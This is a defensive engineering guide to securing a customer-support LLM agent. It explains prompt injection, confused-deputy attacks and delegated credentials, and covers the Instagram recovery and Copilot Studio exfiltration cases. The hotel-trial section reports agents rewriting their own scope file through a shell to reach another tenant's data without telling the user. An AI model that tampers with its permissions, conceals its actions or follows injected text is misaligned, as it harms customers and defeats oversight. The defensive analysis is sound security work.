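# Securing a user-facing LLM agent in production

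## What a user-facing agent is and how it can be abused

A user-facing agent is a program that takes requests from a company's customers in ordinary language and acts on them inside the company's systems. It combines a large language model (LLM), a set of functions that the company exposes to the model (looking up an order, say), and ordinary code that connects the two. A chatbot without such functions can at worst give a bad answer, but an agent can also cancel an order, move money or open another person's records. Securing an agent draws on long-standing parts of computer security, such as access control, rate limiting and logging. Those fields rarely had to deal with a statistical model that picks the next action and can be influenced by anyone able to put text in front of it.

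### The agent loop

The model only reads and produces text. A surrounding program does everything else, including any access to orders or bank accounts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program for OpenAI's coding agent, and a support agent runs on the same cycle. The program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new message. It converts this text into tokens, the small units that a model reads and writes, and sends them to the model. The model outputs either a reply for the user or a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. For a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply, which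 ends the turn. When the user writes again, the context for the next turn includes the earlier messages and tool calls.

This cycle has no built-in limit on its length, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Text also stays in the context between turns, so a hostile sentence that enters in the first turn is normally still there in the sixth.

The running example from here on is an invented online shop with invented figures. The shop has 200,000 customers and a support agent with five tools: search_help searches the help pages, get_order returns the record of an order, cancel_order cancels an order, issue_refund issues a refund, and change_email replaces the email address on an account. The agent handles 20,000 conversations a day with six turns each, or 120,000 turns. A typical turn takes four model calls and three tool calls, so the agent makes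 480,000 model calls and 360,000 tool calls a day.

In one such turn, a customer named Ana might write that her lamp still has not shipped and ask to cancel the order and get a refund. The first model call produces a get_order call with her order number, and the result confirms that the lamp has not shipped. The second model call produces a cancel_order call, the third produces an issue_refund call, and the fourth produces a reply telling Ana that her money is on its way.

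### Prompt injection

By the fourth model call, the context holds text from people the shop trusts to different degrees. The shop's developers wrote the instructions, and Ana wrote the request. The order record includes a product title, which an outside seller may have written if the shop lets them list goods. All of this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Model providers mark the parts with role tags, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. These tags are also tokens in the sequence, and how reliably a model follows them depends on its training.

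*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much a model relies on the style of a text, rather than its role tag, to identify the text's role. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which role tag surrounded a piece of text. The training text was identical under every tag, so the classifiers could not learn from its wording. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. When the entire conversation was tagged as user text, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, which shows that style outweighed the tags. The effect carries over to agents. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

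Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a username. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database cannot run the data as a command. Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, but seven months later he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the problem may never be fully fixed, because a model only predicts the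 next token and does not separate data from instructions. Fortune (2025) reported the same month that OpenAI also thinks a full solution is unlikely.

The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in data that the agent retrieves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) defines both terms more precisely. A direct injection is a request from an authenticated user that conflicts with the developer's instructions, as when a customer tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's confidential pricing algorithm. An indirect injection requires both that the instruction behind an action came from an unauthenticated source and that the action does not serve the user's task. The second condition is needed because many instructions in outside text are harmless. For example, an agent cooking from a recipe page should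 follow its instruction to bake at 350°F. In the shop, an instruction in a product title to call change_email meets both conditions if Ana only wanted a refund.

To apply this definition, a system must know which piece of text caused an action and whether the action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat both as ideal functions that real software can only approximate. Looking for suspicious wording can't replace these judgments. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so the hostile text may look like an ordinary business message.

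### The confused deputy

An agent can also do damage without any injection. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its system directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each write. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

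The shop's agent has the same problem as the compiler if get_order runs under a single service account that can read every customer's orders. Ana enters an order number that is not hers, perhaps by mistyping one digit, and the agent fetches a stranger's name and address. Siu and colleagues define the condition using R, the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent opens a resource for a user although (user, resource) ∉ R, and it succeeds because (agent, resource) ∈ R.

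Indirect injection and the confused deputy need different checks, though they overlap. Some writers treat injection as a variety of the confused deputy because the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, separates the two by using paired tests. The tests in a confused deputy pair differ in what the user may do, while those in a pair for one form of indirect injection differ in whether the document comes from an authenticated source. The distinction matters in the shop, where a check on Ana's rights stops her from reading a stranger's order but does not stop the agent from following an instruction in a seller's product title to change her email address, because Ana is entitled to change it.

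David C advises treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. Common software leaves most of that planning to the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. If a developer exposes issue_refund without adding such a check, the model decides how much to refund.

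Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models in which the attacking text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the forbidden call in 60% of trials on average and the fifteen flagship models in 19%, with high outliers in both groups. These attempts took place in a sandbox and don't measure how often real systems are breached. The test also dates from June 2026 and leaves out newer models. The difference between the groups matters to a shop that pays for 480,000 model calls a day, because it has a strong reason to choose a cheaper model.

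### What can go wrong

An agent can harm the shop or its customers in five ways, and several of them need no attacker.

A user-facing agent can show one customer another customer's data. It can act without authority, such as by refunding an order outside the shop's policy or changing the email address on an account, which may give the account to whoever owns the new address. It can also mislead the user, either by mistake or because someone arranged for it to. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test in which researchers changed only a product's picture and raised the rate at which an agent chose the product from 10% to about 77%. A shopper would have trouble noticing, since the recommendation can still look acceptable.

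The agent can also run up costs. A turn that loops through 400 model calls costs the shop at least a hundred times as much as a typical one, whether a malicious user or a broken tool caused the loop. Lastly, the agent can leave no usable record, so nobody can tell afterwards whether Ana asked for a refund or the model initiated it unprompted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) calls for every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge later. It finds that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements.

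Four of these harms closely match entries in the 2026 risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose rankings many security teams use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that disclosure of sensitive information ranks second and that excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs, has risen from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption is sixth and misinformation seventh. Prompt injection, which is more a route to harm than a harm in itself, ranks first, though it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work so hard to prevent injection that few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rarer than practitioners fear. The experiments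 and the lack of a known fix are better reasons to take injection seriously.

### Two kinds of control

Microsoft (2025) divides defences against indirect injection into probabilistic and deterministic controls, a division that applies to every control in this field. A probabilistic control makes a failure less likely. Examples are instructions that tell the model to distrust retrieved text, and injection classifiers, which are models that label text as a likely attack or as harmless. A deterministic control rules out a particular failure, even though the model remains unpredictable. Such controls are structural because they depend on how the program is built. For example, if get_order can only search the signed-in customer's orders, no wording will make it return another customer's.

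An attacker who can retry is more likely to get past a classifier with each attempt, while a structural control works the same way every time. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of injections. An attacker who sends 100 differently worded attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. A hundred conversations are half a percent of the shop's daily traffic.

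The reason, according to O'Reilly, is that spotting a disguised instruction is an open-ended problem, while checking whether a payment exceeds a limit is a closed one. But a structural control guarantees only the rule written into it. A €50 ceiling on refunds blocks a €500 refund but not an undeserved one of €40. The guarantee also depends on correct code and settings. In Mellafe Zuvic's own prototype of a refund check, the special value NaN ("not a number") passed a simple comparison with the ceiling. In a Salesforce case that O'Reilly recounts, the list of trusted web domains still included one that had expired. User approval is partly structural and partly a matter of chance, because code can hold a refund until Ana clicks a button but can't ensure that she reads what she is approving.

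Probabilistic controls are still useful because some harms can't be checked with a fixed rule, but they cannot be the last defense between an attacker and a tool. When OWASP (2026) announced its new list, it similarly advised assuming that someone will sometimes fool the model and putting enforceable controls around what the model can access, decide and do.

Ana's request passes the controls in the order below, which differs from the order in which an engineer would build them.

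| Point on the path | Control | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ana signs in and the server opens a session | Proof of identity | Structural |
| Her message reaches the server | Rate and spending limits | Structural |
| The program scans her message and, later, each tool result | Injection classifier | Probabilistic |
| The program assembles the context | Session isolation, so that only her own conversation goes in | Structural |
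| The model produces a tool call | The developer's instructions and the model's training | Probabilistic |
| The program holds the call before running it | Tool permissions | Structural |
| The program compares the call with what Ana asked for | Fixed rules, or a second model as judge | Structural for rules, probabilistic for a judge |
| The program returns the result to the model and repeats | Cap on steps; circuit breaker, which halts calls after repeated failures | Structural |
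| The reply leaves for Ana's browser | Egress control on links and images; filter on the wording | Structural for links and images, probabilistic for wording |
| Every point above | Audit log | Prevents nothing by itself, but shows what happened |

Testing happens outside the path, before release and after each change. On the path itself, the most important moment is between the model's output and the program's execution of it. Surapani and colleagues use this moment as their unit of analysis because identity, intent, permission and the origin of the text all have to be considered together there. They ask whether the right person authorised the specific action, which the agent's valid credential does not prove. The shop cannot answer that question about a refund or an email change until its server has identified the customer who is typing.

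## Establishing who is asking

The shop's server identifies Ana before the model reads anything she writes. When she signs in with a password, the server opens a session and gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The cookie holds a random string that means nothing outside the server. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, requires such strings to be at least 64 bits long, which allows about 18 billion billion values. When a message arrives, the server looks up the string, finds Ana's account and obtains a credential for her, a signed proof of her identity and rights.

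The program that runs the agent keeps this credential out of the model's context, so injected text cannot make the model reveal it or swap it for another. When the model produces a get_order call, the program attaches Ana's credential to the request and sends it to the order service. The order service checks the credential's signature and expiry time, reads from it which customer is asking, and searches only that customer's orders.

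Nothing typed in the chat affects this process. Ana can write that she is Ana, but so can a stranger, and the model would receive the same tokens from both. It could only judge how plausible the claim looks, and an attacker will try to make it look plausible. Tool arguments written by the model are no safer. If get_order accepts a customer number, the model's output determines whose orders are opened, so the next control removes identity from tool arguments. The developer's instructions may include Ana's first name so that the agent can greet her, but no service should base a decision on it.

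Ana still has to give the agent some of her authority. The user also delegates authority to the agent in *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The user's identity then informs each access decision and goes into the audit trail.

### Delegating part of the user's rights

The simplest way to connect an agent to an order service is through a shared service account, which is what made the shop's agent a confused deputy. The account gives the agent access to every customer's orders, and the log shows only that the agent made the request. If the agent used Ana's own credential instead, other customers' orders would be protected, but the agent could do everything she can do on the website, and the log would show only Ana.

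A better method is to trade Ana's credential for a narrower one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the standard procedure, also known as RFC 8693. It extends OAuth, a widely used framework for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. ("Token" in the title means a credential, not a unit of text.)

Suppose the model has just produced a get_order call. The program sends Ana's credential and the agent's credential to the authorization server, which issues credentials for the shop's systems. The program also requests access to the order service with permission to read orders. The authorization server validates both credentials and checks that the agent may act for Ana. Her credential can include a field, may_act, that lists who may do so. The server then issues a new credential with Ana as the subject, the agent as the actor, the order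 service as the only valid destination, and an expiry time. In the worked example by Jones and colleagues, the new credential lasts 60 seconds.

The agent's own credential is optional in this exchange. Without it, the new credential identifies only Ana, and the order service can't distinguish the agent from her. Jones and colleagues call this "impersonation" and use "delegation" when the credential names both parties. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, prefers delegation for anything beyond simple operations. When both are named, the shop can give the agent fewer rights than Ana has. For example, it might let her cancel any unshipped order on the website but let the agent cancel only those below a certain value.

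| | Shared service account | Ana's own credential | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders within reach | All customers' | Ana's | Ana's |
| Permitted actions | Everything the agent ever needs | Everything Ana can do on the site | Reading orders |
| Identity in the log | The agent | Ana | Ana and the agent |
| Useful to a thief | Until someone replaces it | Until it expires, perhaps after Ana has left | For 60 seconds at most |

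These benefits depend on how the shop configures the exchange. The standard lets a program request several services and scopes at once, and the resulting credential covers every combination. Two services and three scopes make six combinations, some of which the developer may not have intended, so the program should request a separate credential for each service. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old and new credentials, so if Ana signs out, the new one normally works until it expires. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes, along with a central service that can cancel credentials early. The extra traffic is modest, averaging about four exchanges a second even if every one of the shop's 360,000 daily tool calls needed its own.

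Some calls, such as those to the search_help tool, need no exchange because the tool returns the same public pages to everyone. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts a narrowly scoped, short-lived service account for this kind of lookup.

If the support agent passes work to a second agent, such as one that arranges returns, the second agent can exchange the credential again. The scope should shrink at each step and must never exceed the rights of whoever delegated it. The new credential can list every agent in the chain, but services must base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. Existing standards do not define a consistent format for this chain, so products from different makers may record it differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format.

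### The Instagram account recovery incident

Delegation starts from a verified login, which a customer who has lost her password can't provide. In 2026 attackers exploited account recovery on Instagram. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that helped people who were locked out of their accounts. They could ask it to email them a password reset link. Because of a bug, the system did not properly check that the address they gave matched the one on the account, and it sent reset links to addresses that had never belonged to the account.

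The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April. Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later, though a simple query on an audit log could have revealed reset links going to unknown addresses. The true number may be lower, as SecurityWeek points out. Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication that an outsider had probably entered after a reset through the tool, but some of those logins may have been by the owners. Meta warned users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that the attackers might also have reached connected Facebook and Threads accounts.

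Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from an app, protected the accounts that had it because the reset link replaced only the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the attackers said their method failed on such accounts. The protection would have been much weaker if the support tool could also have reset the second factor.

Meta and the press described the cause differently. Meta wrote that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributed the failure to a bug in separate code. Press accounts said attackers had tricked the chatbot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* reported that attackers asked the bot to link a new email address to the target account. Krebs on Security quoted researcher Ian Goldin, who compared such bots to human support staff deceived by a caller.

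According to press accounts, attackers could reach the bug easily because a chat request was enough to start an account recovery. Meta had announced in March that it was extending AI support, with the power to reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to Meta's letter, the request succeeded because the system lacked a working comparison of two email addresses. That check would have stopped the request however persuasive the attacker was and whatever the model replied.

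Meta's account is therefore the more useful one for an engineer. The reported request resembled one that a real customer with a new address might send, so an injection classifier would have had little to flag, whereas "tricked" suggests a clever manipulation of the model. Still, Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is too generous. The recovery system as a whole let a stranger choose where a reset link went, with only one check to prevent abuse. It was a confused deputy, using its authority to reset passwords for people who did not own the accounts. Whether the model should also have refused is unclear, because the letter does not describe the model's instructions.

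### When to ask for fresh authentication

A correct login shows only that Ana signed in at some point. She may have walked away from a shared computer, or a thief may have copied her cookie. NIST forbids services from treating an access credential alone as a sign that the user is present, because the credential can remain valid long after she has left. With an agent, Ana may also be present but not have asked for the action. For example, a seller's product title can trigger a change_email call in her own session.

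Fresh authentication means proving one's identity again just before a particular action. It would be tiresome on every request, so the shop should reserve it for actions that are hard to undo or that give someone lasting control. Changing an email address meets both conditions, because later password resets go to the new address. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* recommends asking for the current password or other login proof before changing a password or email address, and before shipping a purchase to a new address. get_order and cancel_order need only a valid session, while change_email always needs fresh authentication. A thief gains little from a refund to the card that paid for the order, but a refund to a different card should need fresh authentication.

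To enforce this, the shop gives the agent's usual credentials no permission to change an email address. When the model produces a change_email call, the program stores the new address as pending and opens a form in Ana's browser, outside the chat. Under OWASP's procedure, if Ana has two-factor authentication, she provides the second factor, the shop sends a notice to her current address, and she confirms from the new one. If she has only a password, the procedure requires her to enter it and confirm from both addresses.

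To get confirmation from her current address, the shop can send a code there. The server must send the code only to a contact already on file, which it reads from the account record and never from the conversation or the tool call. A code sent to the new address proves only that someone can read mail there, which an attacker who supplied the address can also do.

Ana types the code into the form, and ordinary software compares it with the stored value. If they match and she has also passed the password check, the authorization server issues a credential for one change to that one address. The model receives only the result of the change, so nobody can get a wrong code accepted by manipulating the model. The rules in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* for codes sent to a separate device would also suit the shop. They require a code to have at least six random digits, work only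 once and expire within ten minutes, and they don't allow a request for a new code to reset the count of failed attempts.

An emailed code is weaker evidence than a second factor. NIST does not accept email as a separate channel for authentication and allows emailed codes only for confirming an address or recovering an account. A thief who already controls Ana's mailbox would receive the code, so the password check still matters. After the change, the shop should notify every contact it had on file, including the old address, and explain how to dispute the change. But a notice is a poor substitute for confirmation. OWASP notes that when an account has only a password, Google notifies the current address without requiring confirmation from it, and warns that this relies on the user's vigilance.

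This procedure is hardest on a customer who wants to change her email address because she has lost access to the old mailbox. She needs account recovery, for which NIST allows a code sent to another contact on file, a recovery code she saved earlier, help from a contact she named in advance, or a repeat of any identity check she passed when she opened the account. If the account has two-factor authentication, one code alone is not enough. NIST accepts that recovery is less convenient than signing in and may involve long waits. The shop's agent can explain the procedure and start it, but it should not be able to skip any steps. Companies will be tempted to let it, because locked-out customers are unhappy and Meta built its tool to help them quickly.

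### Email and phone

Customers also email and call the shop, and an attacker can choose whichever channel has the weakest checks. A sender's address or a caller's displayed number is as unverified as a name typed in a chat. An order number and a postcode prove little more, since both may be printed on a parcel label. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) showed that agents reached by chat, email or phone often failed to verify who was asking. The findings it reported earned over $50,000 in bug bounties.

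The shop can avoid this by requiring the same proof of identity in every channel. Its email agent can answer general questions, but it should reply to any request about an account by inviting the sender to sign in on the website. A caller can approve a login in the shop's app, or use the keypad to enter a code the server sent to the phone number on file. Ordinary code checks the result, and failed attempts count towards the same limit as those in the chat. The phone number then needs as much protection as the email address, and NIST treats changing a number used for such codes as adding a new means of authentication. Until the caller passes the check, the phone agent has no credential for her and can use only search_help.

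## Limiting each tool to what that user may see and do

Ana's credential now reaches the order service with every call, but it protects other customers only if the service uses it to decide which records to search. Many tools instead take the customer's ID as an argument. A developer might write `get_order(customer_id, order_id)` because web programs have long passed such IDs to one another. The model then fills in both values.

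Suppose the service checks that the order belongs to the customer named in the call, and that the caller's credential allows access to that customer. If the agent uses a shared service account that covers all 200,000 customers, the second check always passes. Ana types the numbers from another customer's parcel label, and the model copies them into the call. Both checks pass, and the service returns that customer's order because it checked the agent's access rather than Ana's.

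With conventional software this pattern was reasonably safe. A fixed program chose the customer number, so an attacker had to change the program or steal its credential. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, point out that a model's choice depends on everything in its context, including text from strangers. One successful injection therefore puts at risk everything that the credential covers. They write E(p) for the set of tenants that a user or program p may access, where a tenant is a customer or organisation whose data must stay separate from everyone else's. The records within reach are then

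Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p).

For the shared account, E(p) has 200,000 members. For a credential that the authorization server issued for Ana, it has one.

### Taking the customer from the credential

The safer tool is get_order(order_id). The order service puts the customer number from Ana's credential into the query itself:

```
SELECT status, items, total
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = :order_id           -- written by the model
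  AND customer_id = :customer_id     -- read from the verified credential
```

If the model supplies another user's order number, no row meets both conditions, and the tool reports that it found no order. It should give the same answer for a number that doesn't exist, so that nobody can use the replies to work out which order numbers are real.

Searches need the same treatment. The developer fissible published a demonstration shop in which two customers, Alice and Bruno, have ordered the same desk lamp. When Alice asks for every order containing that lamp, the tool runs normally and returns only hers, because it narrows the search to her orders before applying the model's search terms. In the recorded example, the model then wrongly describes Alice's order as Bruno's, but its reply contains none of Bruno's data.

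In the running example, the two designs compare as follows.

| Event | Shared service account | Credential for Ana only |
|---|---|---|
| Ana mistypes a digit of her order number | May show a stranger's order | No result |
| Ana tries thousands of order numbers | Orders of up to 200,000 customers | Her own orders |
| Hostile text in a product title takes over her session | Orders of up to 200,000 customers | Her own orders |
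| A thief copies her cookie and talks to the agent | Orders of up to 200,000 customers | Her own orders |

The limit applies to each session separately. If 500 customers ask about a product whose title contains malicious instructions, the attack can run in all 500 sessions and reach one customer in each.

### The Copilot Studio demonstration

In 2025 the security company Zenity showed how an attacker can exploit an agent with wide access to customer records. Microsoft had publicised a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Zenity built a simplified replica that answered email and connected it to Salesforce, a widely used customer records system. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the agent had this access so that it could fill in missing details when forwarding a request to the right employee. An email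 containing a prompt injection was enough to make it send customer records to the attacker. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the research, says the attack extracted the company's entire customer database.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls this report sobering, despite an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, notes that the replica ran on a Salesforce test system, so no real customer lost any data. Microsoft has since blocked the injection and paid a bounty of $8,000. Mitchell also reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public agents remain open to similar attacks, but that figure is the number of agents Zenity found on the internet, which doesn't establish that all of them can be broken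 into.

Zenity lists two of the agent's faults as giving untrusted users privileged permissions and accepting messages without authentication. The permissions fault mattered most, and it is still common. Copilot Studio's defaults encourage it. TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* explains that a tool connects by default with the credentials of the person who built the agent, so anyone who chats with the agent can use that person's access.

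Blocking one injection leaves all of this in place. Zenity Labs estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows per round. At that rate, copying one row for each of the shop's 200,000 customers would take 2,000 rounds, which is less than 2% of a day's turns. An email's sender has no verified identity, so with per-user scope the agent would have no credential for any customer and nothing to leak. It could still do its job of choosing the department from the email's text. Ordinary code would then attach the customer's record in a message that only the employee receives.

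### The Stochastic Deputy trials

Baig and colleagues went further than a demonstration and compared tool designs under controlled conditions. They build on Hardy's confused deputy and call a deputy "stochastic" if three conditions hold:

- It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it chooses which of them to use.
- Nothing guarantees that it chooses correctly, and the same input can lead to different choices.
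- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the user.

The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to make it keep track of whose authority it is using. This only works if the program can reliably tell instructions from data, and a language model can't. Testing can't make up for this, because passing every test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

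Their threat model therefore assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent. The attacker can write anything into the context, decide every tool call, send forged requests straight to the tool server and read everything that comes back, and has a valid credential for some tenants. The attacker cannot forge the identity provider's signature, obtain the database password, or run or change code on the server. A design is secure if every row returned still belongs to a tenant that the credential covers. A proof of this does not depend on how well the LLM resists manipulation.

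The trials used data from a hotel management company. In each one, an agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels and was currently dealing with one of them. The researchers varied the tool:

- get_reservations(hotel_id, limit), where the server accepted any of the user's three hotels.
- The same tool, with a standing instruction to the model never to retrieve another hotel's data.
- get_reservations(limit), where the server took the current hotel from the session.

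The researchers also varied the request. Some trials used a harmless control. In others, the user asked for a second hotel's figures, saying they were comparing properties, or the user's message contained a fake system directive, or a guest's note in the returned data contained a prompt injection. The researchers judged each trial from the server's log and ignored what the agent said it had done. They ran 373 trials on eight model configurations, some through a command line and some through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

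The comparison request produced the clearest results. The table gives the number of trials in which the agent obtained the second hotel's data.

| Model | hotel_id as an argument | Argument plus instruction | No hotel_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 11 of 13 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 0 of 2 |
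| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 12 of 56 |

With hotel_id as an argument, agents tried to read the second hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server granted all 26 attempts. The attempt rate is the more informative result, because a server that accepts all three hotels will grant any request for one of them. Only testing could show how often a model would make the request, and the rate ranged from always to never.

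The standing instruction worked every time, but only Claude's results are evidence of its effect, because the GPT-5.6 models had declined without it. With no failures in 33 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The models ranked differently on the obvious injections. With hotel_id available, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini each obeyed the fake system directive in all 18 trials, while Claude and the GPT-5.6 models never did. The note from a guest misled Gemini in 9 of 18 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in none. Claude refused all 26 obvious injections but granted all 18 polite requests. A company's failure rate can change greatly when it switches models or its provider updates one, even if its own code stays the same.

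### Twelve agents that rewrote their own scope

The last column of the table shows that some agents reached the second hotel, even though the tool had no hotel_id argument and should have made that impossible. The tool never accepted a request for the second hotel, but the test system kept the session's scope in an unprotected file, and some agents had a shell, a tool for running commands on the computer. In 12 of the 56 trials, an agent used the shell to make the second hotel the current one and then called the tool again. Seven agents overwrote the file they had been given, five created a new one, and none told the user.

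The researchers' first detector flagged sessions that used an unexpected file, so it caught only the five new ones. They found the rest by checking the log for the scope that applied at each call.

Baig and colleagues suspected that shell access determined whether an agent would forge its scope, so they ran Claude with and without a shell. It didn't forge its scope in any of the 15 trials in either condition. An agent needs some way to write to a file before it can change one, but having a way doesn't mean it will. The company's real system puts the scope in a signed credential, and the server rejected every altered credential the researchers sent. The shop's agent has five tools and no shell, and its program keeps the credential out of the model's reach. If the shop added a general tool for running code or editing files, it would have to check again whether the agent could tamper with its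 scope.

### How far the trials can be trusted

When the trials removed hotel_id, they also narrowed the scope from three hotels to one. A server that kept the argument but checked it against a one-hotel scope would also have refused the second hotel. The server with hotel_id met the paper's formal standard, because the user was allowed to access all three hotels, and a manager who asks to compare their own hotels may well deserve an answer. The results therefore support narrow credentials at least as strongly as short argument lists.

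The shop should both limit Ana's credential to her own account and remove the customer_id argument from its tools. With the limited credential, an attacker gains nothing by changing customer_id as long as the service checks it against the credential, but developers could forget that check in any new tool. Removing the argument takes almost no work. A business customer who orders for twelve branches should pick the branch from a menu on the website, outside the chat, and the authorization server should then issue a credential for that branch alone.

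The study has other limits. It covers one company's system, and three of its four authors work there. The researchers ran only four trials on each of the two small open models. The company's live system uses the weaker of the paper's two database designs, and the researchers tested the stronger one only on a local copy. They also tested whether the login check rejects bad credentials but not whether it accepts good ones. These limits don't affect the central point about the server, which anyone can confirm by reading the code of a tool that takes a tenant as an argument.

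### The storefront test

In August 2026, fissible ran a much smaller test of the same problem. It gave three models tools for looking up and cancelling orders in an invented storefront, then asked them to cancel a stranger's order and to look one up. Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* reports that, without an ownership check in the tools, the most advanced model refused every cancellation but completed every lookup. With the check, none of the three leaked anything, and customers could still see their own orders. According to the title of fissible's own write-up, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 completed 100 of 100 lookups without the check and none with it.

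One developer ran this test on one invented shop, and the same developer publishes the software that supplied the check. A hundred repetitions show that a model answers a particular request consistently, but they show little about other requests or other models. Pixelworx concludes that better training did not shrink the gap, because a smaller open model leaked less consistently. Three models are too few to support a claim about training in general. The GPT-5.6 models in the hotel trials did refuse to read another tenant's data.

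Still, the pattern fits what Claude did in the hotel trials, and Pixelworx's explanation is plausible: a cancellation looks risky, while a lookup looks routine. This is a problem for a support agent, because the shop can restore a cancelled order but can't take back an address that it has shown to a stranger. The underlying mistake is neither rare nor hard to make. *Ship AI with Laravel*, a Laravel News tutorial for web developers, shows that a support agent's lookup tool, when pointed at someone else's order, returns the data at once.

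### Where to put the filter

The query for get_order is safe because a developer remembered to write the filter on its last line. The shop will add tools over the years, and each may search several tables. With n tools and m tables, developers could forget the filter in up to n × m places. A forgotten filter causes no error, and the tool works in every test that uses only one customer's data, but in production it shows customers everyone's orders.

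A more reliable approach moves the filter out of the individual tools and into one of three common places. The first is row-level security, a feature built into PostgreSQL and SQL Server that attaches a rule to a table, such as "only rows with the current customer's number", and applies it to every query. The second is restricted views, which suit databases without this feature, such as MySQL. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. The administrator creates a filtered view of each table and lets the agent's database account read the views but not the underlying tables. The third is a single query module, which needs no change to the database. All tools must build their queries through this module, which always adds the filter and rejects any query written by hand.

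| Location of the filter | A developer forgets it in a new tool | Code opens its own connection to the database |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool | Every customer's rows, with no error | Every customer's rows |
| Single query module | The program stops with an error | Every customer's rows |
| Restricted views | The view adds the filter; a query on the original table fails | The database refuses access to the original tables |
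| Row-level security | The database adds the filter | The database adds the filter, or returns nothing if no customer is set |

Row-level security, views and a query module all prevent the ordinary mistake. Unlike the other two, a query module gives no protection when someone bypasses it, perhaps with a quick script for a sales report that later becomes a tool, because its database account can read everything. The shop should use row-level security if its database has it and views if not, and use a query module only if it can't get permission to change the database.

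With MySQL views, the current customer's number is stored in a variable that any code on the same connection can change, whereas SQL Server can lock the value until the connection closes.

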